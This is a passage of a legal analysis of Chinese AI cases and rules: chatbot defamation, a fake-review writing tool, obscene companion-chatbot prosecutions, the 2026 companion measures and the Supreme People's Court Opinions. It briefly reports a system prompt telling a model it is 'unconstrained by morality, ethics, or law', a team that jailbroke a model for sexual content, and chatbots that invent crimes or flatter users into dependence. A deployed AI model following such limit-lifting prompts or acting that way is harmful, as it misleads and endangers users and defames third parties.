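The complaints also undermine Baidu's claim that it couldn't have foreseen the problem, because the letter reached its lawyers three days before the search that produced the invented conviction. Reports of the judgment give more weight to how Baidu generated the answer than to this timing, so it's unclear whether Li Xiaoliang would have won without complaining first.

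The Nanjing result would fit the Hangzhou court's three levels if a false criminal accusation counts as illegal content, which is plausible because the Interim Measures prohibit infringing people's reputations. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in a comment on Liang's case that the level for illegal content imposes a duty of result, so a provider is at fault as soon as prohibited content appears. Two months later, he took a softer line on defamation in a journal article, *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (Cheng Xiao, 2026), arguing that a provider's statutory duties are duties of conduct and that a false output doesn't by itself prove a breach. If courts adopt the first view, defamation by chatbot comes close to liability without fault, whereas the second lets providers defend themselves by showing that they did what they could.

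### A tool for writing fake recommendations

The falsehoods in the third case were deliberate. Two companies jointly ran an AI writing tool, available as a website, an app and a WeChat mini-program. Users could enter a product's name and brand and, with one click, get a personal recommendation of several hundred words in the style of a well-known social media platform. They didn't need to have bought the product or visited the place they were recommending. The tool used names associated with the platform and encouraged users to post the results there.

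The platform's rules require people to share real experiences. Its operator sued the two companies for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan, including the operator's reasonable expenses. According to EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*, the court held that the platform had spent years building up a collection of authentic posts and that competition law protected its interest in them. The court also found that the companies had breached their duty of care in how they ran the tool and what they ran it for.

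The purpose mattered because it determined what the companies could be expected to know. Anyone can ask a general chatbot to praise a hotel they have never seen, but the provider has no particular reason to suspect this, because most requests for writing help are honest. These two companies had chosen the platform, copied its tone and designed the buttons. Posting invented experiences was close to the ordinary use of their product, so they could know about it without having to predict misuse. The Hangzhou courts had reasoned similarly about Tentacle, which displayed other people's characters under a heading of its own.

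Someone who had stayed at the hotel could also have used the tool honestly, to write up the visit. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst whom EHangzhou quotes, sees nothing wrong with such help and objects only to the fabricated experiences. A company could keep the honest use by asking users what they did and building the text from their answers. Users could still lie, but the false details would then come from them rather than from the tool.

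The ruling protects the platform's business rather than the shoppers whom the posts misled. It also leaves open whether the provider of a general chatbot would be liable for offering a "product review" template among many others. That provider would have a better defence, because such a template names no platform and has more honest uses. But a template that invents a personal experience without asking the user for a real one would be hard to justify.

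### What should a defamed person get?

The 100,000 yuan for the platform looks large compared with the apology to Li Xiaoliang. Scholars disagree about what people in his position should receive. Part of the disagreement is over whose statement a chatbot's answer is.

Cheng considers AI output the provider's own content. The provider selects and labels the data, designs the model and decides how to train it, and regulators require it to prevent false and harmful outputs. In his view, the provider is therefore unlike a forum that stores other people's posts, and it can't escape liability by acting promptly after a notice. The drafters of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions instead favoured applying the notice rule by analogy.

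Cheng would also allow providers the defences that any speaker has. They would not be liable for true statements, fair opinions or trivial errors, such as calling a professor an associate professor. Liability would also depend on what the user requested. If a patient asks what crimes a dentist has committed and the chatbot invents a robbery, the output is a false statement of fact. But a short story in which the dentist robs a bank, written at the patient's request, is fiction, and only someone who passes it off as true should be liable.

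The publication requirement is the most awkward part of Cheng's argument for people bringing claims. A statement can lower someone's reputation only if a third person learns of it. Cheng therefore concludes that an answer about you, shown only to you, normally doesn't count as published, and that you can't create a claim by spreading it yourself. He makes an exception if other people have probably seen the answer, for instance because you are famous.

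Li Xiaoliang found the false answer by searching for himself, so he might have lost under a strict version of this rule. The Nanjing courts still found defamation, and the context supports them because Baidu displayed the answer in a public search engine and suggested the question that produced it, so other people could easily have seen it. Defamation would be harder to establish if the answer appeared deep in a long private conversation. Xu Wei would make it easier for claimants by accepting a false output as initial proof that someone's reputation has suffered and leaving the provider to show that it hasn't, because people increasingly believe what chatbots tell them.

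They also approach remedies differently. Cheng mainly distinguishes between orders to stop a falsehood and damages for it. Under Article 995 of the Code, a person can demand that an infringement of their reputation stop, even if nobody was at fault. The dentist could therefore get an order against further accusations even if the provider had taken every sensible precaution, but to get damages she would have to prove intent or negligence.

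Xu, who has argued elsewhere for liability without fault, is more willing to hold providers liable, but he favours modest awards and would usually give nothing for distress. He makes an exception for providers that ignore a valid notice. If a user republishes the falsehood, he thinks the user should pay for the resulting harm. Courts already make users pay in such cases. Workers' Daily describes a blogger in Hangzhou who posted an AI-written article that falsely presented an unrelated business as a major subsidiary of a well-known company. The blogger had to pay the company 30,000 yuan, whereas Baidu paid Li Xiaoliang nothing.

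Because actual losses are so hard to calculate, Xu also proposes that legislators set a range of damages. They considered 500 to 1,000 yuan per victim when drafting the Personal Information Protection Law, but dropped the idea because a single data leak can affect enormous numbers of people. Xu thinks this risk is much lower with chatbots, which usually repeat a falsehood about one person. He doesn't name a figure, but a similar amount would barely pay for a lawyer's letter, so it would help only if claimants could recover their legal costs separately.

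Xu's most useful proposal is that providers send a correction to users who received a false answer. Providers could identify these users because they generally keep records of conversations for some time. If sending individual corrections cost too much or intruded on users' privacy, the provider could publish them on a dedicated page. Xu would not add an apology, which he thinks suits deliberate wrongs better than careless ones. The Nanjing courts did nearly the opposite. A letter of apology may have given Li Xiaoliang some satisfaction, but it did not inform a potential client who had read that he was a convicted criminal.

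Sometimes a provider can't reliably stop a model from repeating a falsehood about someone. Traditional damages cover harm that has already happened, but the person harmed mostly wants to stop it from happening again. Xu would let courts compensate for future repetitions if they are likely at the time of trial and the provider has no effective way to prevent them. He accepts that this won't deter large providers, because many people suffer small harms, few of them sue, and each receives little. He would therefore rely on regulators' penalties to make prevention worthwhile.

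### Proving fault inside a model

The strongest objection to the fault rule is that fault is hard to prove in practice. The dentist can save a screenshot of the false accusation, but she can't see the training data, filters or test results, and without them she can hardly say what the provider did wrong.

Cheng reduces the problem by treating a breach of a relevant statutory duty as negligence. This helps with breaches that an outsider can observe, such as ignoring a report of illegal content, but much less with poor data labelling. If the provider has complied with its statutory duties, Cheng would ask whether it could have prevented the error with the technology available at the time. Answering that also requires information that the provider holds.

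He also proposes a test for chatbots that search the web. When search is off, a court should allow for how hard it is to eliminate hallucinations. When search is on, the provider resembles someone who republishes other people's information, and it should make reasonable checks. It has done enough if the answer cites a real page, even if that page is wrong. It is negligent if the link is fake or the quotation appears nowhere online.

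An ordinary user can apply this test without access to the model, which is a considerable advantage. But it would have given the wrong result in the Nanjing case, where Baidu's answer apparently cited a real judgment about a different man. The test must also require that the cited page support the statement about the person in question, which a user can usually check.

Another solution is to make the provider prove that it was careful. Xu cites two drafts of an AI law by Chinese scholars, one of which would presume fault in general and the other only for "critical" AI. Courts can't introduce such a presumption themselves, but they can expect a provider to explain its conduct. Cheng notes that in the Tentacle case, the Hangzhou courts described a provider as careful if it "can prove" that it took measures in line with the technology of the time. The provider in Liang's case won largely because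 it had evidence of such measures ready, including its warnings and its use of retrieval. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions have since added guidance on evidence in AI cases.

This works reasonably well against a company that keeps good records, but it can also reward a provider that documents a full set of standard measures and still runs a model that often confuses people with the same name. For someone like the dentist, the most useful evidence may therefore be a dated complaint. It proves that the provider knew about the accusation, which makes any repetition much harder to excuse, though it doesn't show how the model works.

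## Companion chatbots: a criminal case and new rules

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or romantic partner, and may talk to the same user every day for months. In the Beijing virtual-companion case, the claimant was a celebrity whose name and face the app had used, but a chatbot's messages can also harm its users. China has responded with a criminal prosecution over sexual content and with new rules on emotional dependence, self-harm and children.

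### The Alien Chat case

Two developers in Shanghai created the Alien Chat app in May 2023 and released it in app stores the following month. They marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. Members chatted with AI characters, and the app ranked the most popular ones and rewarded their creators. A language model from outside China generated the characters' replies. Cao (2026) reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that by April 2024 the app had more than 116,000 users, including 24,000 paying members, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about US$520,000) in fees. A user then reported the app, police arrested the developers, and the app shut down.

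The district police examined 12,495 chat passages from 150 paying members and classed 3,618, or 29%, as obscene. Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports that the obscene passages came from 141 of the 150 members. The sample left out free users, so it doesn't show how common such chats were overall.

The central issue in the case was the system prompt, a developer's standing instruction to the model that applies to every conversation. The developers had repeatedly rewritten theirs. Zhang Yushuo (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the prompt allowed explicit sexual content and told the model that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers reviewed characters' background stories but not the conversations between users and the model.

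In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case in January and May 2026 and issued its final judgment on 3 December. The Beijing News' *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026) reports that the court kept both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit.

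The authorities had disagreed about the charge from the start. Police detained one of the developers for producing obscene materials. Prosecutors approved his arrest for both producing and disseminating them, then charged him only with disseminating. The trial court changed the charge back to producing. Article 363 of the Criminal Law covers both acts and sets the same range of sentences for them, which helps explain why the final change did not affect the prison terms.

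### Does a developer "produce" a private chat?

The trial court treated the developers as producers for two main reasons. It found that they had played a decisive part in making the obscene content, because the model would not have kept generating it without their repeated changes to the system prompt. It also cited the Interim Measures, which hold providers responsible for outputs as producers.

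Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, replied that his client had changed the prompt to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. He told the South China Morning Post that the foreign models available at the time tended to produce pornographic replies anyway, and that users had steered the conversations (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argues that the developers provided a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. He questions punishing the developers for helping when nobody has charged the users.

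A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, rejected a similar argument about users in a case described in Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Zheng, formerly a leading AI programmer at a large games company, and five others had jailbroken a model and built a paid service for sexual chats and pictures. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and earned about 170,000 yuan. The court said that users could choose characters and type requests only within a system the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output. It convicted all six of producing obscene materials and gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None appealed.

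The Yuyao case is the easier of the two, because the team set out to copy a foreign pornographic chatbot. Zhou's explanation for the Alien Chat prompt is hard to believe, since by his own account the prompt told the model that "explicit sexual content" was "expected". It is harder to determine how much of the content the prompt caused. Zhou asked the appeal court to hear AI experts and to allow experiments on whether the same prompt would necessarily lead to pornographic replies. That test is too strict, because a model's replies vary. It would be more informative to send the model the same user messages with and without the developers' prompt, then compare how often it produced obscene replies.

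The Interim Measures add little to the criminal case. They apply even to a provider whose filters fail by accident, whereas this offence requires intent and a profit motive. They also took effect after Alien Chat launched, as Zhou pointed out, though the app then ran for another eight months without the required assessment or filing. A provider that trains its model to refuse sexual requests, but whose model sometimes fails to, is in a very different position from these developers. Its main criminal risk is under Article 286-1, if it defies an order to correct the failures.

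The two sides also disagreed about privacy. The trial court accepted that one-to-one chats did not have the features of dissemination, but still considered them seriously harmful to society. Zhou asked who had been hurt, since nobody else saw the chats. Xu Hao, a lawyer whom Cao quotes, responds that the chats may be private but the platform is open to the public, including minors. By adding "disseminating", the appeal court seems to have moved towards Xu's view. The first reports of the judgment don't explain the change. If sending a reply to the member who asked for it counts as dissemination, the offence could cover any paid chatbot that someone has deliberately set up to write obscene text. A ruling based on Alien Chat's public rankings would be much narrower.

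Courts also have to decide how to count obscene material, which affects the sentence. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the Yuyao case, thinks they should discount the large number of items that AI can produce with one click, and distinguish closed conversations from public distribution. That seems sensible, because thresholds designed for videos or magazines would make almost any AI case seem large-scale.

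Zhou argued that regulators should have begun with a warning or an order to correct the problem, especially for a start-up that had not built the model. In response to the arrests, some other developers have added to their lists of blocked words and invited users to test their filters, according to the South China Morning Post.

### From the draft to the final rules

Alien Chat's developers faced prosecution for sexual text their app generated. The CAC's newer rules deal more with how a long relationship with a chatbot affects the user. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes these rules as a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on controlling content.

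The CAC published a draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), on 27 December 2025 and took comments for four weeks. The CAC and four other bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

The draft covered any AI service that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people, which could have included nearly every chatbot. The final measures apply only if the emotional interaction is "continuous". They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuous emotional interaction. A general chatbot is therefore exempt when it helps with a spreadsheet, but its position is less clear when a user confides in it every night. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), think the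 definitions are still too imprecise and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| User states an intention to commit suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with suitable help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Contact details at registration | Required for minors and older users | Required for users generally |
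| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need a guardian's consent for other companion services |
| Older users | No simulated relatives | Ban removed; clear warnings and help with using the service |
| Reminder that the user is talking to an AI | Clear notice, plus a pop-up at first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | Effective notice, plus a prominent reminder on signs of dependence |
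| More than two hours' continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines in the measures themselves | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed |

Most of these changes lighten the duties, but the rule for minors became much stricter. The draft would have let parents allow a 16-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend, but the final text doesn't. The provider must also offer a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of real life. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. If the provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch the account to the minors' mode or take other prescribed measures,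 and give the user a way to object.

A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors helps explain the concern. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). That last finding is worrying, though it doesn't prove dependence.

The final text also prohibits a service from flattering or indulging users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. An endlessly agreeable character is a large part of what companion apps sell, so the rule affects their core business. The measures do not define how much agreement is excessive.

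A provider must carry out a security assessment once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and submit the report to the provincial cyberspace office. Launching a companion service or adding a companion function also triggers an assessment, whatever the service's size, so Alien Chat would have needed one at launch. The assessment covers how the service recognises and handles users in crisis, its training data, complaints, and users' ages and time spent on the service. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect the company. App stores have to check for the assessment and filing, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

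Some providers may also face an expert ethical review. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, separate measures from March 2026 require one for certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Wen, a 20-year-old student, signs up for a virtual boyfriend. The provider must ask for her age and other necessary details, such as an emergency contact, and she enters her mother's number. The provider must also make clear that she is talking to an AI.

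If a user talks to a companion chatbot for more than two hours, the app must remind them, in the chat or in a pop-up, to keep an eye on the time, but it doesn't have to end the conversation. If the provider has noticed that the user is becoming dependent on the chatbot, it must also remind them prominently that AI is generating the replies.

Wen then writes that she has failed her exams and cannot bear it any longer. Once the provider detects such extreme distress, it must promptly generate replies that calm her and encourage her to seek help. It cannot simply keep the character in its romantic role, and the replies must never encourage or glorify suicide.

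A few minutes later she writes that she is going to kill herself tonight. The provider has to intervene, for example by giving her suitable help, and promptly contact her mother. The draft would also have required a member of staff to take over the conversation. The final text allows this but doesn't require it, so software can handle everything. The final text also sets no deadline in minutes and doesn't expressly require a call to the emergency services if Wen's mother doesn't answer.

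If Wen asks to leave the chat, the provider must let her, because another article forbids it to keep users talking when they want to stop. That rule makes sense for an app trying to hold a bored user's attention, but in a crisis it means the provider can't rely on the character to keep her company until help arrives, so the call to her mother becomes more urgent.

If the provider misses the warning and Wen comes to harm, regulators can fine it between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan. The maximum, about US$30,000, is small compared with Alien Chat's income from fees, but regulators can also suspend the service. Wen or her family would have to claim compensation under the Civil Code. Their claim would have some support from Liang's case, in which the Hangzhou Internet Court said it would expect more care from services offering emotional companionship.

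Dropping the human takeover removes a trained person who could ask Wen what she means, notice that she is not role-playing, and stay with her. But a large service would need such people at every hour, and many of the alarms would be false. The compromise would be more convincing if the final text set a standard for the software used instead of people, such as how many explicit statements of suicidal intent it may miss in a test. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* had warned that companies would find it extremely hard to turn the draft's duties into working measures.

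The protection also starts late for some adults. A 30-year-old with severe depression gets special treatment only after showing signs of dependence or distress, whereas a 15-year-old or a 75-year-old gets it from the day they register. Dong and Wang criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and want them to consider mental state too.

### What providers did before July

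The clearest response so far has been to withdraw features. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed the characters that users had created before the rules took effect. Tencent also announced that it was suspending the agent features of its chatbot, Yuanbao, according to Xinhua.

Users complained, and Fortune (2026) reports that some uninstalled the apps in protest, while others uploaded their old chats to different apps to try to bring their virtual partners back. The final measures help these users a little, because they require providers to let users copy their chat histories as well as delete them, whereas the draft mentioned only deletion. ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps, which specialises in AI characters and stories. Angela Zhang, the law professor, doubts that the rules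 will disrupt companion services much, since companies are working on alternatives.

These withdrawals show that large companies took the rules seriously, but not that the remaining apps can recognise a user in danger or keep a determined teenager away from a virtual partner. Checking that would require testing the apps with scripted conversations, including indirect hints of suicide and harmless role-play, and recording what each app does.

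### The privacy objection

A provider can't notice that Wen is suicidal without analysing what she writes. Because it can't know in advance which conversations will show such a risk, it has to monitor all of them. Identifying minors has the same drawback, since a company that doubts a user's stated age needs either documents or clues from the chats.

The final text makes both duties subject to users' privacy but doesn't explain how to reconcile the duties with it. It drops the draft's general duty to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, as well as a duty to tell the authorities about users who posed serious safety risks. But it protects privacy less than the draft did on training data, giving companies more freedom to use ordinary chats, though a confession like Wen's would probably still count as sensitive health information.

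Defenders of monitoring can reasonably argue that another automated check reveals little new to providers, which already scan prompts and replies for banned content. It is more intrusive for a person to read the chat or for the company to telephone a relative. Through a false alarm, Wen's mother could learn of a relationship, an illness or a sexual orientation that Wen had disclosed only to the chatbot. The measures give adults no right to refuse the call, even if the emergency contact is part of the problem.

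Stored chats can also be read by people the user never considered. In the Alien Chat case, police examined thousands of passages from paying members, none of whom were on trial. Someone who knows this may confide less, or run an open model on their own computer, where no provider will notice if they are in danger.

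## The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026

The rules on companion chatbots leave compensation to the Civil Code, and until September 2026 the Supreme People's Court had not given judges general guidance on applying the Code to AI outputs. The Opinions (Fafa [2026] No. 10) took effect on 7 September, the day the court published them. Their 24 articles cover general principles, harm to people and consumers, intellectual property, procedure and crime, and the courts' working methods. Articles 3, 7, 8 and 12 and the rules of evidence matter most for outputs.

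### Fault as the starting point

Article 3 confirms the Civil Code's default rule of fault liability. To decide whether someone was at fault, and to what degree, the Supreme People's Court wants judges to weigh the setting in which the AI operated, how autonomous and transparent the AI was, and the size of the risk. For developers and providers, judges also consider what precautions they took and what was technically possible. For users, judges consider how far they could foresee and control the harm.

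Judges had already been weighing most of these factors, but the article doesn't rank them, and some could support either side. For example, a provider has less control over each output of a highly autonomous system, which suggests less fault, but it also chose to release a system it could not fully control. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, writes that the standard for fault is still too hard to apply.

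The Opinions cover AI products in a separate article. In *规则转译*, an analysis for Legal Daily, law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) explains that AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, falls under product liability because it can directly injure people or damage property. To decide whether the product was defective, a court considers its nature and purpose, its ability to learn, and how much control the user had. Generative AI mainly outputs information, so the fault rule applies. Even in medical or financial uses, the fault rule still applies, but the provider must take more care. This distinction supports the Hangzhou Internet Court's earlier decision to treat a chatbot as a service.

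A talking toy is harder to classify. If it tells a child to swallow a battery, the harm comes from its words, just as it would with a phone app. Fault liability seems to apply under Sun's explanation, since the toy itself injures nobody, but product liability would apply under Xu Wei's view of physical devices.

### The notice rule in Article 7

Article 7 covers outputs that infringe reputation, privacy and other personality rights. It deals separately with outputs that the model produces on its own and those that a user maliciously induces.

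| | Model produces the content on its own | User maliciously induces it |
|---|---|---|
| User's liability | None mentioned | Liable |
| Provider's liability | If it fails to act in time after notice | If it fails to act in time after notice |
| Measures named | Stop generating the content | Stop generating the content, block the prompts |
| Extent of provider's liability | The harm caused | As in Article 1195: the harm that delay added, jointly with the user |

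The notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the person's real identity. As Sun points out, it doesn't need a web address, which a private conversation wouldn't have. Article 7 doesn't specify how quickly the provider must act.

It is also unclear whether "the harm caused" includes harm from before the notice. Excluding that harm seems more natural, because under this article the provider's wrong is its failure to respond.

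Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended the notice rule in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). He argued that an output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the prompt. A provider cannot foresee every prompt, and there are too many outputs to predict, review and block individually. But once notified, the provider can and should act.

The rule is least helpful for privacy. If a chatbot reveals someone's medical history, Xu considers the harm established as soon as the model generates it, because anyone could have asked the same question. A notice can only prevent further disclosures.

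Article 7 also has no counterpart to the declaration that a forum user can submit to contest a notice. When a chatbot makes an accusation on its own, nobody can defend the accusation. A man who really was convicted of fraud could send his identity card and a misleading document, and the provider would have little reason to refuse him. Users would be unlikely to complain about an answer they never saw. The main safeguard is the requirement for preliminary evidence, so providers should examine that evidence properly.

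### One accusation, from notice to recurrence

Suppose that on 1 October a patient shows Ms Li, the dentist from the earlier examples, a chatbot's answer stating that Li has been convicted of fraud. Li opens ten new conversations and asks in neutral words who she is. The accusation appears in six. She sends the provider proof of her identity, screenshots of the prompts and answers, and a police certificate showing that she has no criminal record.

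The repeated tests are worth doing because courts, according to Sun, should consider how the prompt affected AI-generated content submitted as evidence and whether repeated tests gave consistent answers. For example, if Li had asked how long she spent in prison for fraud, the provider could have blamed the question, as Baidu did in Nanjing.

On 3 October the provider starts blocking any answer that contains both Li's full name and the word "fraud". On 15 October another patient asks whether Li is trustworthy, and the chatbot replies that she served time for cheating patients. The filter doesn't block this answer because it doesn't contain the word "fraud".

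Whether the provider is liable for this answer depends on what counts as the "infringing content." It makes more sense to treat it as the claim that Li committed a crime than as only the original sentence. The provider would then have to take steps that could reasonably be expected to stop that claim in ordinary use. The Guangzhou Internet Court set a similar standard when it ordered Tab to prevent Ultraman images in response to normal prompts. If the content were only the original sentence, the provider would have done enough, and Li would have to send a new notice for every new wording. That would make Article 7 nearly useless, because chatbots rarely repeat themselves word for word.

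On this reading, the result would probably depend on how seriously the provider took the first notice.

| Response to Li's notice | Probable result when the accusation returns |
|---|---|
| None for three weeks | Liable |
| Blocks one word without testing other wordings | Liable, because other wordings were easy to foresee |
| Checks answers about Li for any accusation of crime, tests the check, but misses one unusual reply | No damages, but it must act on a second notice |

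The provider in the example did the second of these. Li could expect an order for the provider to stop making the accusation and perhaps to apologize, as in the Nanjing case. Her claim for money would be much stronger if the second patient testified that she cancelled her treatment because of the answer.

### What "stop generating" can mean

An engineer can't delete the accusation from a language model the way a forum deletes a post from its database, because the model has no entry for Li. Its weights reflect patterns across an enormous amount of text, which may not contain the accusation at all. The model may have combined Li's name with a report about another dentist, in which case there is no false document to remove.

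Sun describes Article 7 as extending the safe harbour to cover generating content as well as spreading it. This changes the provider's task considerably, because taking down a post removes a copy that already exists, while stopping generation means controlling answers the model has not yet produced, for as long as the service runs.

Refusing every question that mentions Li is the quickest way to stop the accusation, but it would also hide accurate information. Li Xiaoliang, the Nanjing lawyer, has the same problem with Baidu's chatbot.

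A more precise measure is to have a second model check each draft answer about a dentist called Li and block any that accuse her of a crime. This would catch "served time" as well as "fraud". It would still miss some hints of a crime, and it might block a true report about a different dentist with the same name.

The provider could also give the model a correct statement about Li whenever a user asks about her. Users would still get a useful answer, but the provider would have to keep a file on Li that records the accusation she wants to suppress. The provider could instead train the model further, but this cannot guarantee that the claim won't return.

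Article 7 doesn't specify which of these measures is required. When a notice concerns one named person, checking draft answers by meaning seems a reasonable minimum for a large provider. This is consistent with Zhou's point that providers can't review everything in advance, because after a notice the software only has to check answers about the person who complained.

This is harder for smaller companies that build on someone else's model, because they can only filter its answers. It is also harder for developers of open models, who can correct their own service but not the copies other people have downloaded.

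Li might also tell the developer not to train on public information about her. Article 6 generally permits reasonable use of such information for training if the person has not clearly refused. But her refusal would not change a model that the developer has already trained.

### Injunctions

A false accusation or fake video can do most of its damage in days, but a lawsuit may take months. The Civil Code already lets people ask a court to stop an infringement of their personality rights before it causes harm that is hard to repair. Article 8 of the Opinions explains how to use this power in AI cases.

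At the press conference, Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in an AI-made sexual rumour. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that the applicant needs evidence of the fake and of the irreparable harm that will follow unless it is stopped promptly. The court can then order the user to stop. It can also order online platforms and AI services to take necessary measures, which matters when nobody can identify the user.

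According to Fang, a person can apply for an injunction before filing a lawsuit. Cheng Zijiao, a commentator for The Beijing News, argues in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) that an injunction today helps a victim far more than a judgment in six months.

The measures must suit the case and go no further than necessary, as Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in 央视新闻's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). An order to remove a particular video easily meets that test, but an order against a chatbot's accusation is harder to write. Banning all answers about Li would suppress far more than the falsehood, while banning one sentence would not stop the chatbot from rewording it. The court could instead prohibit the provider from telling users that this dentist has a criminal conviction and let the provider decide how to comply. Li could then test the chatbot herself and return to court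 with the results.

### Getting evidence from the provider

Li can prove what the chatbot told her, but the provider holds the logs, the filter settings and the test results. She can ask the court to collect or preserve evidence that she cannot obtain herself for objective reasons. If a party holds relevant electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court can accept the other side's account of what the data would show.

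In the example, Li would ask for records of the filter and of any tests between 3 and 15 October. If the provider refuses, the court could accept her claim that it never tried another wording. The rule is harder to use if the provider says it kept no records, since that is different from withholding them. A Shanghai appeal court dealt with that problem in Wang's voice case, three weeks after the Opinions came out, and held against a company because its training records were missing.

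Article 17 requires judges to guide the parties in producing evidence and to involve experts when technical questions arise. According to People's Court Daily, the final version is stricter than the draft because the court's adjudication committee asked for these duties to be mandatory. Mandatory duties should help claimants who can't afford an expert and may not know which records to request.

Anyone who uses AI to write a court document, including a claimant, must disclose this and check the contents. Sun links this rule to hallucinated legal citations. Courts can punish people who use AI to fabricate evidence, so Li should keep her original conversations as well as the screenshots.

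### A producer to regulators, a host in court

Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible as producers of their outputs, while Article 7 of the Opinions treats them much like forums that host other people's posts. People's Court Daily reported that the drafters drew an analogy with older online infringement. The analogy is weakest when a model generates a false accusation that no user asked for.

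Formally, the two texts don't conflict, because only the Opinions deal with private disputes. A regulator could penalise a provider for the first accusation against Li even if she could not get damages for it. But courts have not treated regulatory duties and civil liability as separate. The Guangzhou Internet Court used breaches of the measures as evidence of fault, and the Nanjing appeal court regarded Baidu as the producer and publisher of its AI answer.

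Courts can still reason this way if Article 7 is not the only route to liability for such outputs. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) summarises the rule as exempting providers from compensation if they promptly delete content after a notice. The text of Article 7 is narrower, making a provider liable for ignoring a notice but not stating that a prompt response removes liability for earlier carelessness.

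A court could therefore still use Article 3 to examine what the provider did before the notice. That seems the better interpretation, because Article 3's factors include precautions against infringement. Zhou's explanation, that providers can't check every answer individually, also doesn't excuse a design fault such as attaching a lawyer's photo to another man's conviction. Baidu has applied for a retrial, so the Nanjing case may become an early test.

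### The missing red-flag article

The Opinions have no separate article on the red-flag rule, but the adjudication committee rejected the idea that providers can therefore ignore obvious problems until somebody complains. It told People's Court Daily that courts may apply Article 1197 when a provider ignores an obvious likelihood of infringement, and that companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility. Members of the drafting team also addressed the point in a published commentary.

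These statements leave judges free to apply Article 1197, but they carry less weight than an article in the Opinions would. They also don't specify how obvious an infringement must be.

Article 1197 is easiest to apply to a tool designed for abuse. At the press conference, Si mentioned the trade in one-click AI software that undresses people in photos. If Article 7 were the only rule, the seller could wait to act until each victim discovered a picture and sent a notice. Under Article 1197, a court could hold the seller jointly liable with the users, since the seller knows what they will do with the software.

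The article is harder to apply to the accusation against Li because no user committed a wrong. A court would have to apply it by analogy or rely on Article 3. If courts treat false criminal accusations as errors that providers should expect, notice will matter much less in such cases than Article 7 suggests.

Under Article 4, someone who trains AI on a person's voice without consent and generates a recognisable imitation infringes that person's rights, regardless of Article 7. A company that deliberately clones an actor's voice therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the actor never sent a notice.

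### Copyright follows a different approach

Article 7 covers only personality rights. Article 12 deals with outputs that infringe copyright, and the court's officials say liability under it depends mainly on control and care. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, said that nobody escapes liability just because AI made the content. China Youth Daily lists the factors he gave: the technology and business model, each party's role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took, and who profited. The Hangzhou Internet Court had weighed much the same factors in the Tentacle case.

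Article 12 also divides the burden of proof. The copyright owner must first provide preliminary evidence that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the original. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence of where the training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. If necessary, it must also provide a scientific explanation. Li Jian justified this by saying that outsiders can't obtain the information.

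If a model draws a fox that closely resembles a little-known illustrator's character, the illustrator has no way of finding out whether the developer used her drawings. Under Article 12, the developer has to disclose its records if it wants to argue that the resemblance is a coincidence. In 第一财经's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls this the most significant breakthrough in Article 12.

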